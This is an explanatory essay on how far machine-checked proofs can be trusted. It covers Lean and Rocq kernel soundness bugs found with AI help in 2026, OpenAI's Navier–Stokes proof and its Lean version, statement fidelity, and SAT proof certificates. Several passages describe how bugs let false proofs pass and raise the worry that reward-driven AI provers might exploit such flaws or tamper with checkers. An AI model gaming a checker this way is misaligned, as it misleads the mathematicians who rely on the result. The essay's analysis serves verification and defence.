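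The text of the proof took about 1.3 billion steps in HOL Light's kernel, which ran in roughly five hours. The proof also depends on some 23,000 inequalities, which took about 5,000 hours of computing to check, spread over 600 separate HOL Light sessions. The team used Isabelle, another proof assistant, to show that a list of about 20,000 graphs (networks of points and lines) left none out.

No kernel checked the whole Kepler conjecture in one run. The main session proved that the conjecture holds if the list of graphs is complete and the inequalities are true. A routine checked that the 600 sessions had used compatible definitions, and the main session then took their results as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof.

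### What Adams would still examine

Adams argues that somebody independent should audit formal proof projects, and notes that nobody had thoroughly audited any of the three largest. A sceptical auditor would rerun everything to check that the parts combine into the final theorem, and would look for added axioms that contradict one another. The auditor would also check that the formal statement means the same as the informal one, which depends on every definition the statement uses. If the work was split over several sessions, as in Flyspeck, the auditor must also check that the pieces fit together.

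The displayed form of a theorem can also mislead readers. HOL Light does not display the types of variables. The statement "every *x* equals every *y*" is false for numbers but easy to prove for a type with only one member. A reader who cannot see the types cannot tell which theorem the kernel accepted.

The kernel itself may be faulty. Adams writes that virtually every theorem prover has at some time accepted false statements. Kuncar found a contradiction in how Isabelle let users give one name several meanings, caused in part by an attempt to fix an earlier contradiction. HOL Light's logic is simple and well studied, but its programming language left ways around the kernel. One of them let a program alter a name inside a theorem that the kernel had already approved. Adams printed an extract from Flyspeck in which he had changed one lemma into a false statement that HOL Light still accepted.

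He expects an honest team to run into such flaws only rarely. Even so, he wants auditors to assume bad intentions, because a contributor who knows of a back door might be tempted to use it to earn more or finish on time. This was a precaution against people in 2016, but it now also applies to AI models, since they write proofs and get their rewards from a checker.

### Kernel bugs in 2026

In 2026 AI models became good at finding flaws in proof checkers. A researcher using Anthropic's Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Contradictions had turned up in that kernel before, including one in its check that recursive functions finish, and Adams had found their frequency "unnerving" for such a mature system. In July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel accepted one kind of declaration even when its value mentioned an undefined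 variable. Lean's developers added the missing check, which the kernel already made for ordinary definitions and theorems.

According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), Hulin's bug created no new danger because only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use it, and such programs already had more direct ways to cheat. Lean's developers therefore tell anyone who receives a proof from an untrusted source to use comparator, which the bug did not affect. This tool takes the finished proof out of the process that built it, has it rechecked, and confirms that it proves the agreed statement.

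Comparator did not protect against the next bug. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody has proved or disproved it. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" with no visible gaps. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

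Leo de Moura, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), explains that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The first was in the Lean kernel's code for nested types, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. When the kernel built an auxiliary type for one of these, it dropped some of the original type's arguments without checking them. Nanoda did check them, but it had the second bug, a failure to verify the name of a type elsewhere. That bug had already been fixed, so Kumar's proof passed a week-old version of nanoda but not the current one. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

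De Moura stresses that the bug was in the program and that Lean's logic, as defined on paper, remains sound. Kumar thinks the two flaws surfaced so close together by coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that strong models able to find such bugs had become available at that time.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more routes to a false proof, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean's developers fixed all three in a patch on 21 August:

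- **Remembered answers.** The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by calculation. It saved its positive answers in groups, so that if *a* equalled *b* and *b* equalled *c*, it took *a* to equal *c*. But its test is incomplete and sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, so its answer about *a* and *c* could depend on which questions had come before. The kernel now saves an answer only for the exact pair it compared. Nanoda rejected the false proofs built on this flaw.
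- **An unclear case treated as "no".** Lean has special rules for proofs, which depend on recognising whether a term is a statement or data. When the kernel could not work this out, it treated the term as data instead of rejecting it. Nanoda had the same flaw and accepted the same false proof. Lean4lean, a third kernel, is believed to be free of it. The developers changed the check so that it rejects such terms, and then found a copy of the old check elsewhere in the kernel and had to repair that as well.
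- **An overflowing counter.** Lean counts how many references there are to each object in memory, so that it can reuse the space when nobody needs the object any more. If the counter overflowed, it could corrupt memory that the kernel was still using. Lean now keeps such objects permanently. Kernels that do not use Lean's memory management were not affected.

A false proof can also be accepted without any fault in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines that Lean 4.33.1 marked as a correct proof of a theorem that took Andrew Wiles years to prove. Lean has an option that lets a proof rely on running compiled code instead of having the kernel do the calculation. Using this option adds the compiler and the compiled functions to the trusted base. One of these functions, which extracts parts of a text, behaved differently when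 compiled than under its logical definition. Lean's developers have since corrected it.

### More kernels and stricter checks

The Lean team's response relies on having several kernels. In a talk in June 2026, the Lean developers listed their own C++ kernel, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself. An online Kernel Arena hosts these kernels, and anyone can submit one. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them is wrong, and someone can investigate. This is Weyuker's pseudo-oracle applied to kernels. Two kernels can still share a mistake, just as two ordinary programs can.

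Kernels that share code are even less useful, as Adams warned. Lean4lean contained the nested-type flaw from the Collatz case because its author had copied that part of the design from Lean's own kernel. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro is also trying to prove in Lean that the checker is correct. This work has exposed one soundness bug, but it evidently had not yet covered the part that wrongly accepted the Collatz proof.

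An accidental error in a proof rarely gets past two different proof checkers, but an author trying to get a false proof past both can search for one that exploits a flaw in each. De Moura concludes in his postmortem that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs, but that users have to keep both kernels up to date.

The developers have also added checks to Lean's official kernel. It used to generate the induction rule for a new type and install it without checking it again. According to Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 (2026), the kernel now checks the generated rule as it would one supplied from outside. It also rejects numbers above a set size, and Lean requires a newer version of the external library it uses for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could produce false results. That library was already part of the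 trusted base, as comparison with kernels that did not use it would have revealed.

A commenter on the forum Hacker News worried that a model trying to pass the check might find it easier to tamper with the copy of nanoda that people download than to find a soundness bug in it. A second kernel doesn't help if the attacker has replaced both.

### How serious are these bugs?

Lean's developers can say that the bugs are rare in practice and do not last long. According to the notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026), Selsam's three routes all need deliberately constructed input, so they do not endanger a mathematician who is only checking their own work. In an older mailing-list thread with Matthias Schmalz, Isabelle's co-creator Lawrence Paulson wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, though he had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties.

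Human checking is a weak standard for proofs. Bernstein keeps a list of mistakes in published proofs in *Proof errors*. An entry from October 2026 records counterexamples that the company Axiom Math found to more than thirty published claims connected with the classification of finite simple groups, a central result of modern algebra. Referees had presumably read most of the papers containing those claims.

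Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) list five soundness bugs and a possible sixth, and two of them could mislead people who used comparator without another kernel. Counting Selsam's three, Lean's developers fixed at least eight in about a month. Nobody knows how many remain, and a burst of discoveries is as likely to mean that searching has improved as that few bugs are left. The argument that normal work never triggers these flaws has the same limit as KataGo's record against normal players. It is good evidence about honest users, but little evidence about a proof written by a system that has been rewarded for getting proofs accepted.

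### Paulson's objection to large kernels

Paulson responded to the Collatz affair in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic. He said he was not gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and there might be a monstrous new one tomorrow. But he asked why Lean's kernel has to do so much. He wrote that only systems that store complete proofs as objects seem to need everything in the kernel.

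The details of the bugs support him. In HOL Light, the code that defines new types sits outside the kernel and must derive every property of a type through the ten basic rules. If it skips a check, the derivation fails and the user sees an error. In Lean, the same kind of mistake led to an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The flaws involving remembered answers and unclear cases were also in machinery that HOL Light's kernel doesn't contain. Lean has tended to add more of this machinery, and Broekhoff (2025) notes that Lean 4, the current generation, extended the kernel in several ways.

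In the Hacker News discussion of Paulson's post, commenters gave reasons for the larger kernels of Lean and Rocq. People who use these systems often want to run the programs they reason about, and a kernel that can evaluate functions makes this practical. Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem depends on such evaluation. HOL Light must do every calculation as a chain of elementary steps, which is probably part of why Flyspeck needed thousands of hours for its inequalities. One commenter proposed keeping a very simple kernel and adding faster routines only after someone has proved them correct.

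Paulson has the stronger argument about security, at least for now. A small kernel would not have prevented the memory flaw, and HOL Light's back doors show that a simple logic does not make a secure program. But a large kernel gives an attacker more places to look for flaws, and AI models have made that search easy.

### Seventeen million lines

The largest test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a central unsolved problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He said in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) that a printed proof would be far too long for any human to check. He published about 17 million lines of Lean instead. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

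A few days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any proof claimed to be verified in Lean: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code for Alpöge's proof and got the same file, and that comparator confirmed it proves the agreed statement. Every available kernel accepted the proof, including nanoda, which took 28 minutes. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the option behind the Fermat "proof".

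Buzzard's last question is still a matter of judgement. A flaw shared by every kernel would not show up in these checks, and the Collatz disproof had also passed two of them. But the kernels were now up to date, and the developers had spent months closing the known gaps. Andrew Sutherland, who ran the checks at MIT, put the chance of something being wrong at about zero.

His first question was easy to answer in this case, because Lean's mathematical library already contained a one-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had not written. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations also passed checkers that outsiders had built, according to de Moura in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* (2026). Mathematicians still disagree about whether that proof answers the original question about the equations.

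## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid such as water or air. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

The left side is the acceleration of the fluid at each point, and *u* is its velocity. On the right, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the internal friction that tends to smooth motion out) and *f* is any outside force. The condition ∇·*u* = 0 means the fluid neither expands nor contracts. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth.

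In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. Its official description contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution:

- **A:** With no outside force, every smooth starting flow in unbounded space continues smoothly for ever, with bounded energy.
- **B:** The same holds in a space that repeats itself periodically.
- **C:** In unbounded space, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for ever.
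- **D:** In a periodic space, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts for ever.

OpenAI claimed to have proved statements C and D. The force in C may be zero, so a fluid that broke down without a force would prove C and refute A. But a proof of C that uses a force leaves A open, and both could be true. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), a paper on a related flow, notes that OpenAI's theorem does not settle the unforced statements. People can therefore disagree about whether OpenAI answered the original question. The proof meets the institute's specification, which has always allowed a force, but nobody yet knows whether a fluid can break down without one.

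### Why the force has to be smooth

In OpenAI's theorem, an outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, moves only within a bounded region and keeps a finite energy, yet the fluid's top speed grows without limit as the time approaches 1. The Clay statements require the force to stay smooth even at the moment of breakdown, which is the difficult part. It is easy to choose a motion that becomes infinitely fast, put it into the equations and define the force as whatever is left over, but that force normally becomes infinite too. In the theorem, the terms of the equations become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

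Two mathematicians at Fudan University have since rewritten the argument for human readers. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) construct a swirling core that shrinks as it speeds up. When the time left before the breakdown falls by a factor of 100, the speed rises by slightly more than a factor of ten and the core becomes about ten times narrower and shorter. Its energy stays finite because its volume falls about a thousandfold while the square of its speed rises only about a hundredfold.

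This core does not work by itself, because part of the leftover force still becomes infinite in a ring-shaped shell around the axis. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain how OpenAI's proof removes this part by adding short-lived, rapidly oscillating pulses to the flow. The velocity in a pulse averages to nearly zero, but the product of two of its components does not, so the pulses carry momentum across the shell. If the pulses have the right strengths, this transport cancels the infinite part on average. The cancellation leaves smaller errors, which further pulses and corrections reduce. Repeating this process endlessly leaves a force that is smooth right up to the breakdown.

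This design needs the force. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol prove in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) that solutions with the structure of OpenAI's flow near its singular point stay regular if the force is analytic in space. Roughly, a force is analytic if its values in any small region determine it everywhere. A zero force is analytic, so a flow of this kind could not break down without a force.

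### 88 hours for the proof and 17 for the Lean version

OpenAI began work on the proof on 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay problems. The rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, they had found a blow-up under an outside force for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

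OpenAI gave different groups of AI agents different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove A or B and others C or D. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. As a warm-up, nearly 100 of them worked on the Euler equations for about 50 hours and found a blow-up that needs no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. NPR estimated the computing cost at $6–10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model that OpenAI had just begun to release, took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

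The Lean version would once have been by far the slower part. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) recalls a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took forty working hours. He assumes that a page of research takes twenty times as long, which gives 132,800 hours for OpenAI's 166 pages. Comparing this with the 17 hours the Lean version took exaggerates the saving, because those are clock hours and many machines may have been running. A commenter under his post guessed that the computing cost one or two million dollars, about a tenth of what the human work would have cost. Even if that guess is right, a company can now formalise a long paper over a weekend.

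Mathematicians got much less from the written paper. Buckmaster, who is not a neutral reader, called it "terribly written" in his interview with NPR. Javier Gómez-Serrano said the text does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to another. Mathematicians trust the result mainly because of the Lean version. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement about the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. They argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding. OpenAI set up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and present new results, but the group will not advise the company on how fast to pursue them.

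### What Lean checked

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls the Lean code the most important part because anyone can check it without trusting OpenAI on the mathematics. This is right about the steps of the proof. OpenAI's public repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contains two final theorems about Navier–Stokes, one for statement C and one for statement D. Lean's acceptance means that these theorems follow from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the code, so a reader doesn't need to check the intermediate lemmas.

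A reader still has to compare the two final theorems with the Clay description, along with every definition they use, including those of a solution, a smooth force and bounded energy. This comparison checks statement fidelity, meaning that the formal statement matches what people meant. The errors to look for depend on the theorem. A definition of "solution" that is too strict makes it easier to prove that no solution exists, while one that is too loose makes it easier to prove that solutions always exist. For example, a definition that accidentally required something impossible would rule out solutions for every fluid. Lean's conventions can also loosen a definition without anyone noticing. Lean sets the derivative of a function to 0 at points where it has no derivative, so if a definition didn't require velocities to be differentiable, some jagged functions would count as smooth flows.

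Such mistakes have happened with this problem. In January 2026, members of Lean Zulip (2026), a chat forum for Lean's users, discussed someone's claim to have solved it using a ready-made formal statement. Tomas Skrivan thought the statement was wrong, partly because it gave each solution a real-number end time, whereas the Clay problem is about solutions that last for ever. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements in Lean's package index, marks two of its other entries, the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem, as incomplete and "not a valid target".

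OpenAI's repository includes instructions for comparator, the tool that checks that a proof proves the agreed statement. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the second kernel, nanoda, is optional. Someone who runs comparator without it relies on Lean's own kernel alone, which accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture six weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

The formal theorems also differ from the main theorem of the written paper, which describes one flow that blows up at time 1. Statement C is stronger in one respect, because it rules out every smooth solution that lasts for all time. The paper gets from its main theorem to Statement C by proving uniqueness: if two smooth solutions with bounded energy have the same initial conditions and the same force, they must agree until time 1. A solution that lasted for all time would therefore have to match the flow that blows up, so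 it could not remain smooth.

### A wrong proof with a correct Lean version

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that a Lean check does not also confirm the argument in the written paper. They begin with a simple theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claims that both factors are non-negative. But at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which is non-negative when *x* ≥ −1 because both factors are.

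They gave the incorrect proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. Lean had therefore verified a different argument, but someone who saw only the acceptance might conclude that it had verified the original.

This happens because a system told to produce a Lean proof of a given statement succeeds as soon as Lean accepts one, whether or not it resembles the original proof. If the original contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it. This is useful to anyone who just wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it is a problem for anyone who takes the result as a review of the paper.

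Bastounis and colleagues found similar departures in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code. One concerns functions of two variables that repeat periodically, like a pattern on wallpaper. Let *N* be the operation that takes the rate of change of such a function along a certain fixed direction, and *N*⁻¹ the operation that undoes it. Write ‖*F*‖ₘ for the largest size that a function *F* and its derivatives up to order *m* reach. The two versions of the estimate are:

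- Written paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* × ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean code: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* × ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

The constants *C* and *K* may depend on *m* but not on *F*. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of *F* to reach the same conclusion.

The Lean code needs one more derivative of *F* than the paper does because it bounds a sum differently. *F* can be written as a sum of waves, each with a frequency *k*. Undoing *N* can enlarge a wave by a factor of up to about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives enlarges it by |*k*|ᵐ. A bound on *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* keeps the original wave smaller than about 1/|*k*|ᵐ⁺⁴, so each wave contributes at most about 1/|*k*|³. With two variables, the sum over all frequencies is finite whenever the power is greater than 2, so the paper's four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean code relies on a general lemma that works with the fourth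 power, so it needs a fifth. Both versions are correct, since the function has derivatives of every order, and the rest of the Lean proof goes through with five.

Another mismatch affects the uniqueness argument that connects the blow-up to statement C. In one step, the paper bounds the effect of the pressure difference between two solutions near the edge of a large ball. The bound in the Lean code also depends on how quickly the velocities vary in space. To prove its bound, the paper cites a textbook theorem about an operation on functions, while the Lean code uses a simpler fact about the same operation and makes up the difference with a standard inequality. The system that wrote the Lean code had to prove every fact it cited, which may be why it chose the simpler one.

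The three researchers say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but argue that the written proof, including its lemmas and intermediate results, deserves the same peer review as any other. GPT-6 Astra helped them find the mismatches, taking about three minutes for each, but they describe the manual checking as very time-consuming.

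OpenAI does not seem to have replied. A defender could point out that in the repository OpenAI promises formal versions of the paper's "results", not of its proofs, and that the final theorems match the results people care about. This answers part of the criticism, but the intermediate results matter too, because other mathematicians will use them. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) have already inserted a shrunken copy of OpenAI's flow into other smooth flows, so that each breaks down under a suitable force. They need the flow itself and the fact that it stays within a bounded region, but OpenAI's two headline Lean theorems establish only that no lasting smooth solution exists. Anyone who wanted Lean's assurance for the flow itself would have to find the relevant theorem deeper in the code and read its definitions too.

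### Can a program translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about how hard faithful translation can be. They imagine a textbook author who writes down a polynomial *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) with integer coefficients. The author defines *m* as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p* = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, sets *r* = 1/(*m* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The remark is trivial if *r* exists, but *p* = 0 may have a solution for every *n*, in which case neither *m* nor *r* exists.

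A careless translation into Lean hides the problem. With *p* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, every *n* has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets *m* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the remark as a theorem.

According to the theorem, no program can decide, for every such polynomial with at least nine variables besides *n*, whether *m* exists. Even a program that could solve the halting problem (whether any given program will eventually stop) could not do so. It could test each *n* in turn and would eventually find one without a solution if there were one, but otherwise it would keep testing for ever. The authors then build definitions with more alternating conditions of this kind to obtain questions at every level of a standard hierarchy of difficulty. They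 summarise this as showing that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

The summary claims more than the theorem supports in practice. The theorem concerns a translator that must always answer correctly for every possible text. Similarly, no program can decide the truth of every mathematical statement, yet people and programs regularly prove theorems. The theorem does not apply to a translator that sometimes declines to answer, as the authors acknowledge. One could also translate the remark as "if *m* exists, then …", which states the author's hidden assumption without deciding whether it holds. The theorem has no bearing on whether a particular translation, such as OpenAI's, is faithful.

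In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 declarations that Lean had accepted. Lean users who examined the work found serious problems. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta said it had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the successes in the algebraic geometry book were exactly the results already in Lean's mathematical library. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly by using other AI models. The errors were in the formal statements themselves, and Lean cannot check whether those match the textbook.

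### Millions of lines and how much of them to read

Other large results appeared at around the same time. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, list several of them:

- Anthropic reported a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI models had produced largely on their own in eleven days. Bastounis and colleagues put its length at 13 million lines.
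- On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by AI. One gives a new upper limit on the work needed to multiply two large square tables of numbers, and comes with a Lean proof. For tables with *n* rows, the number of steps would grow roughly as *n* to the power 2.25, compared with 3 for the method taught in schools and about 2.37 for the best bound known in 2025.
- On 26 October the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. It has about 43.1 million lines and took 24 days, with mathematicians and engineers directing AI agents that built on existing formal work.

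At ten seconds a line, one person would need about sixty years of full-time work to read Axiom's proof. But the length of a proof hardly affects how much a person must read to trust its theorem. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader has to check only one formal statement, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. It lists these groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, as eighteen infinite families and 26 exceptions. The largest exception has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. The formal statement must define every group on the list correctly, or the theorem will not be the one mathematicians know.

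The classification is also a real example of what Bastounis and colleagues showed with their small polynomial. Axiom's counterexamples had shown that some published claims connected with the classification were false, but the company's Lean proof established the classification itself.

Fountoulakis and colleagues also counted preprints about formalising mathematics, which rose from about fifteen a month in early 2024 to about 160 in September 2026. Lean can check as many proofs as people can pay to produce, but people have to read the statements. A commenter on Cook's post expected the bottleneck to shift to getting the statement right, though he added that cheap proofs make it easier to revise it and try again.

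### The proof's standing in November

According to *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls*, no refereed independent verification of OpenAI's proof existed on 12 September 2026. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that the Clay Institute had not accepted the proof. An early decision was unlikely because the institute's rules require a solution to be published and then accepted by mathematicians over a period of at least two years. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

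The pair of papers by Lei and Ren is the closest thing to a review of the written argument. They call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original contribution. Their version is meant to be readable, but at over 280 pages it is much longer than the original, partly because they keep the calculations explicit. They also replaced OpenAI's treatment of the inner core with a simpler model that explains it better, and they calculate the pressure once in each round of corrections instead of several times.

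Lei and Ren, both specialists, wrote out every estimate of the proof, so they would probably have noticed a false step, and they reported none that would endanger the result. Their papers are themselves preprints, so other mathematicians still have to check them. The Lean code remains the stronger evidence that statements C and D are true, but it could not show, as these 280 pages do, that specialists followed the paper's reasoning and can explain why it works.

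## Solver answers too long for anyone to read

Lei and Ren could rewrite OpenAI's proof for human readers because specialists can follow its main ideas. Some computer proofs consist almost entirely of millions of separate cases, and nobody knows whether a readable version exists. Many of these proofs come from SAT solvers, which engineers use to check chip designs and mathematicians use to settle questions about finite arrangements. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some choice of values makes a formula true, where the formula combines true-or-false variables with operations such as AND and NOT (Vardi, 2014). The formula is satisfiable if such a choice exists and unsatisfiable otherwise.

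Both answers appear in a small puzzle that goes back to the mathematician Issai Schur. The task is to colour the whole numbers from 1 to *n* red or blue so that no sum *a* + *b* = *c* has all its numbers in the same colour (*a* and *b* may be equal). For *n* = 4, colouring 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue works. For *n* = 5, no colouring works. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. But then 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. If 1 is blue, the same argument works with the colours exchanged.

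To give this puzzle to a solver, a programmer uses one variable per number, true for red and false for blue. Each sum becomes two clauses, which are lists of conditions where at least one must hold. The sum 1 + 4 = 5 gives "1, 4 or 5 is red" and "1, 4 or 5 is blue". The solver tries values, follows their consequences, and records a new clause whenever a combination fails, so it never tries that combination again.

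When the answer is "satisfiable", the solver returns the values. In a weak version of the puzzle, *a* and *b* must be different numbers. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) reports that a solver divided the numbers from 1 to 207 into five classes, none of which contains two different numbers and their sum. To check the result, a reader confirms that every number appears exactly once, then goes through the 10,609 pairs of different numbers whose sum is at most 207 and confirms that no pair is in the same class as its sum. A computer does this almost instantly, and a person could do it in about thirty hours.

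When the answer is "unsatisfiable", there are no values to return. This is usually the result a chip designer wants, since it can mean, for example, that no input makes the circuit give a wrong result. But a faulty solver that missed a solution would return the same answer.

### Programs that return evidence

The remedy is a certifying algorithm, a program that returns evidence that its answer is correct. McConnell and Mehlhorn's team recommended such programs after the bug in their software for drawing networks. One of their simplest examples amounts to dividing people into two teams so that no two rivals are on the same team. If this is possible, the program returns the teams. If not, it returns a ring with an odd number of people, each a rival of the next. Teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of people.

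In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Blum and Kannan had already proposed checking a program's individual answers. According to McConnell and colleagues, the paper was mainly about ordinary programs, which return an answer without any evidence. Casting out nines is an old check of this kind. To test 43 × 47 = 2021, add the digits of each number until one digit is left, which gives 7, 2 and 5. Since 7 × 2 = 14, and 1 + 4 = 5, the product passes. But 2012 would pass too, so this check can miss a wrong answer, whereas an odd ring is conclusive proof.

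For an unsatisfiable formula, the certificate is a list of further clauses, each of which the checker can derive from the formula and the clauses before it. The list ends with the empty clause, which cannot hold because it has no condition that could be true. These lists can be enormous, and most computer scientists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate of any kind.

### Four clauses, step by step

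Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with two variables and four clauses:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

The certificate adds two clauses. Each comes with a hint, a list of the earlier clauses that the checker should use, in order:

5. *x* (hint: 1, 2)
6. the empty clause (hint: 5, 3, 4)

To check clause 5, the checker assumes that *x* is false. Clause 1 can then hold only if *y* is true. But clause 2 fails, because it holds only if *x* is true or *y* is false. The assumption is therefore wrong, and *x* must be true. The checker needs no assumption to check the empty clause. Clause 5 makes *x* true, clause 3 then makes *y* true, and clause 4 fails, so no values satisfy all four clauses.

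Without hints, the checker would have to search all the clauses for one that forces a value. This is trivial with four clauses, but a large computation may produce trillions. DRAT, the standard format of the 2010s, has no hints, so its checkers have to search, while LRAT, introduced in 2017, includes hints. An untrusted program can supply the hints, because a sound checker rejects any step whose hint does not lead to a contradiction.

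Some useful steps do not follow from the formula. "Let 1 be red" is an example, since the puzzle also has solutions in which 1 is blue. Swapping the colours turns any solution with a blue 1 into one with a red 1, so adding this clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Both formats allow such steps if they pass a separate test.

### Two hundred terabytes, then two petabytes

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The American mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the whole numbers can be split into two parts with no triple inside either part. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that no such split exists. The numbers up to 7824 can be split this way, but those up to 7825 cannot.

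The formula for 7825 has 18,944 clauses, two for each triple. The solver divided the problem into a million cases by fixing the values of some variables, and 800 processor cores worked through them in about two days. The proof has to show that the initial simplifications did not affect the answer, that each case is contradictory, and that the cases together cover every possibility. It takes up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after heavy compression. Since few people could download that much, the team published a 68-gigabyte description of the cases, which anyone can use to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time and check it in another 16,000.

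The next record came from Schur's puzzle with five colours. Mathematicians had known since 1994 how to colour the numbers up to 160. In *Schur Number Five*, Heule (2017) proved that no such colouring exists for the numbers up to 161. His solver ran for less than three days on a large cluster, using just over 14 years of processor time, and derived 11 trillion clauses. The proof takes up more than two petabytes and would fill about a trillion pages if printed at 2,000 characters a page.

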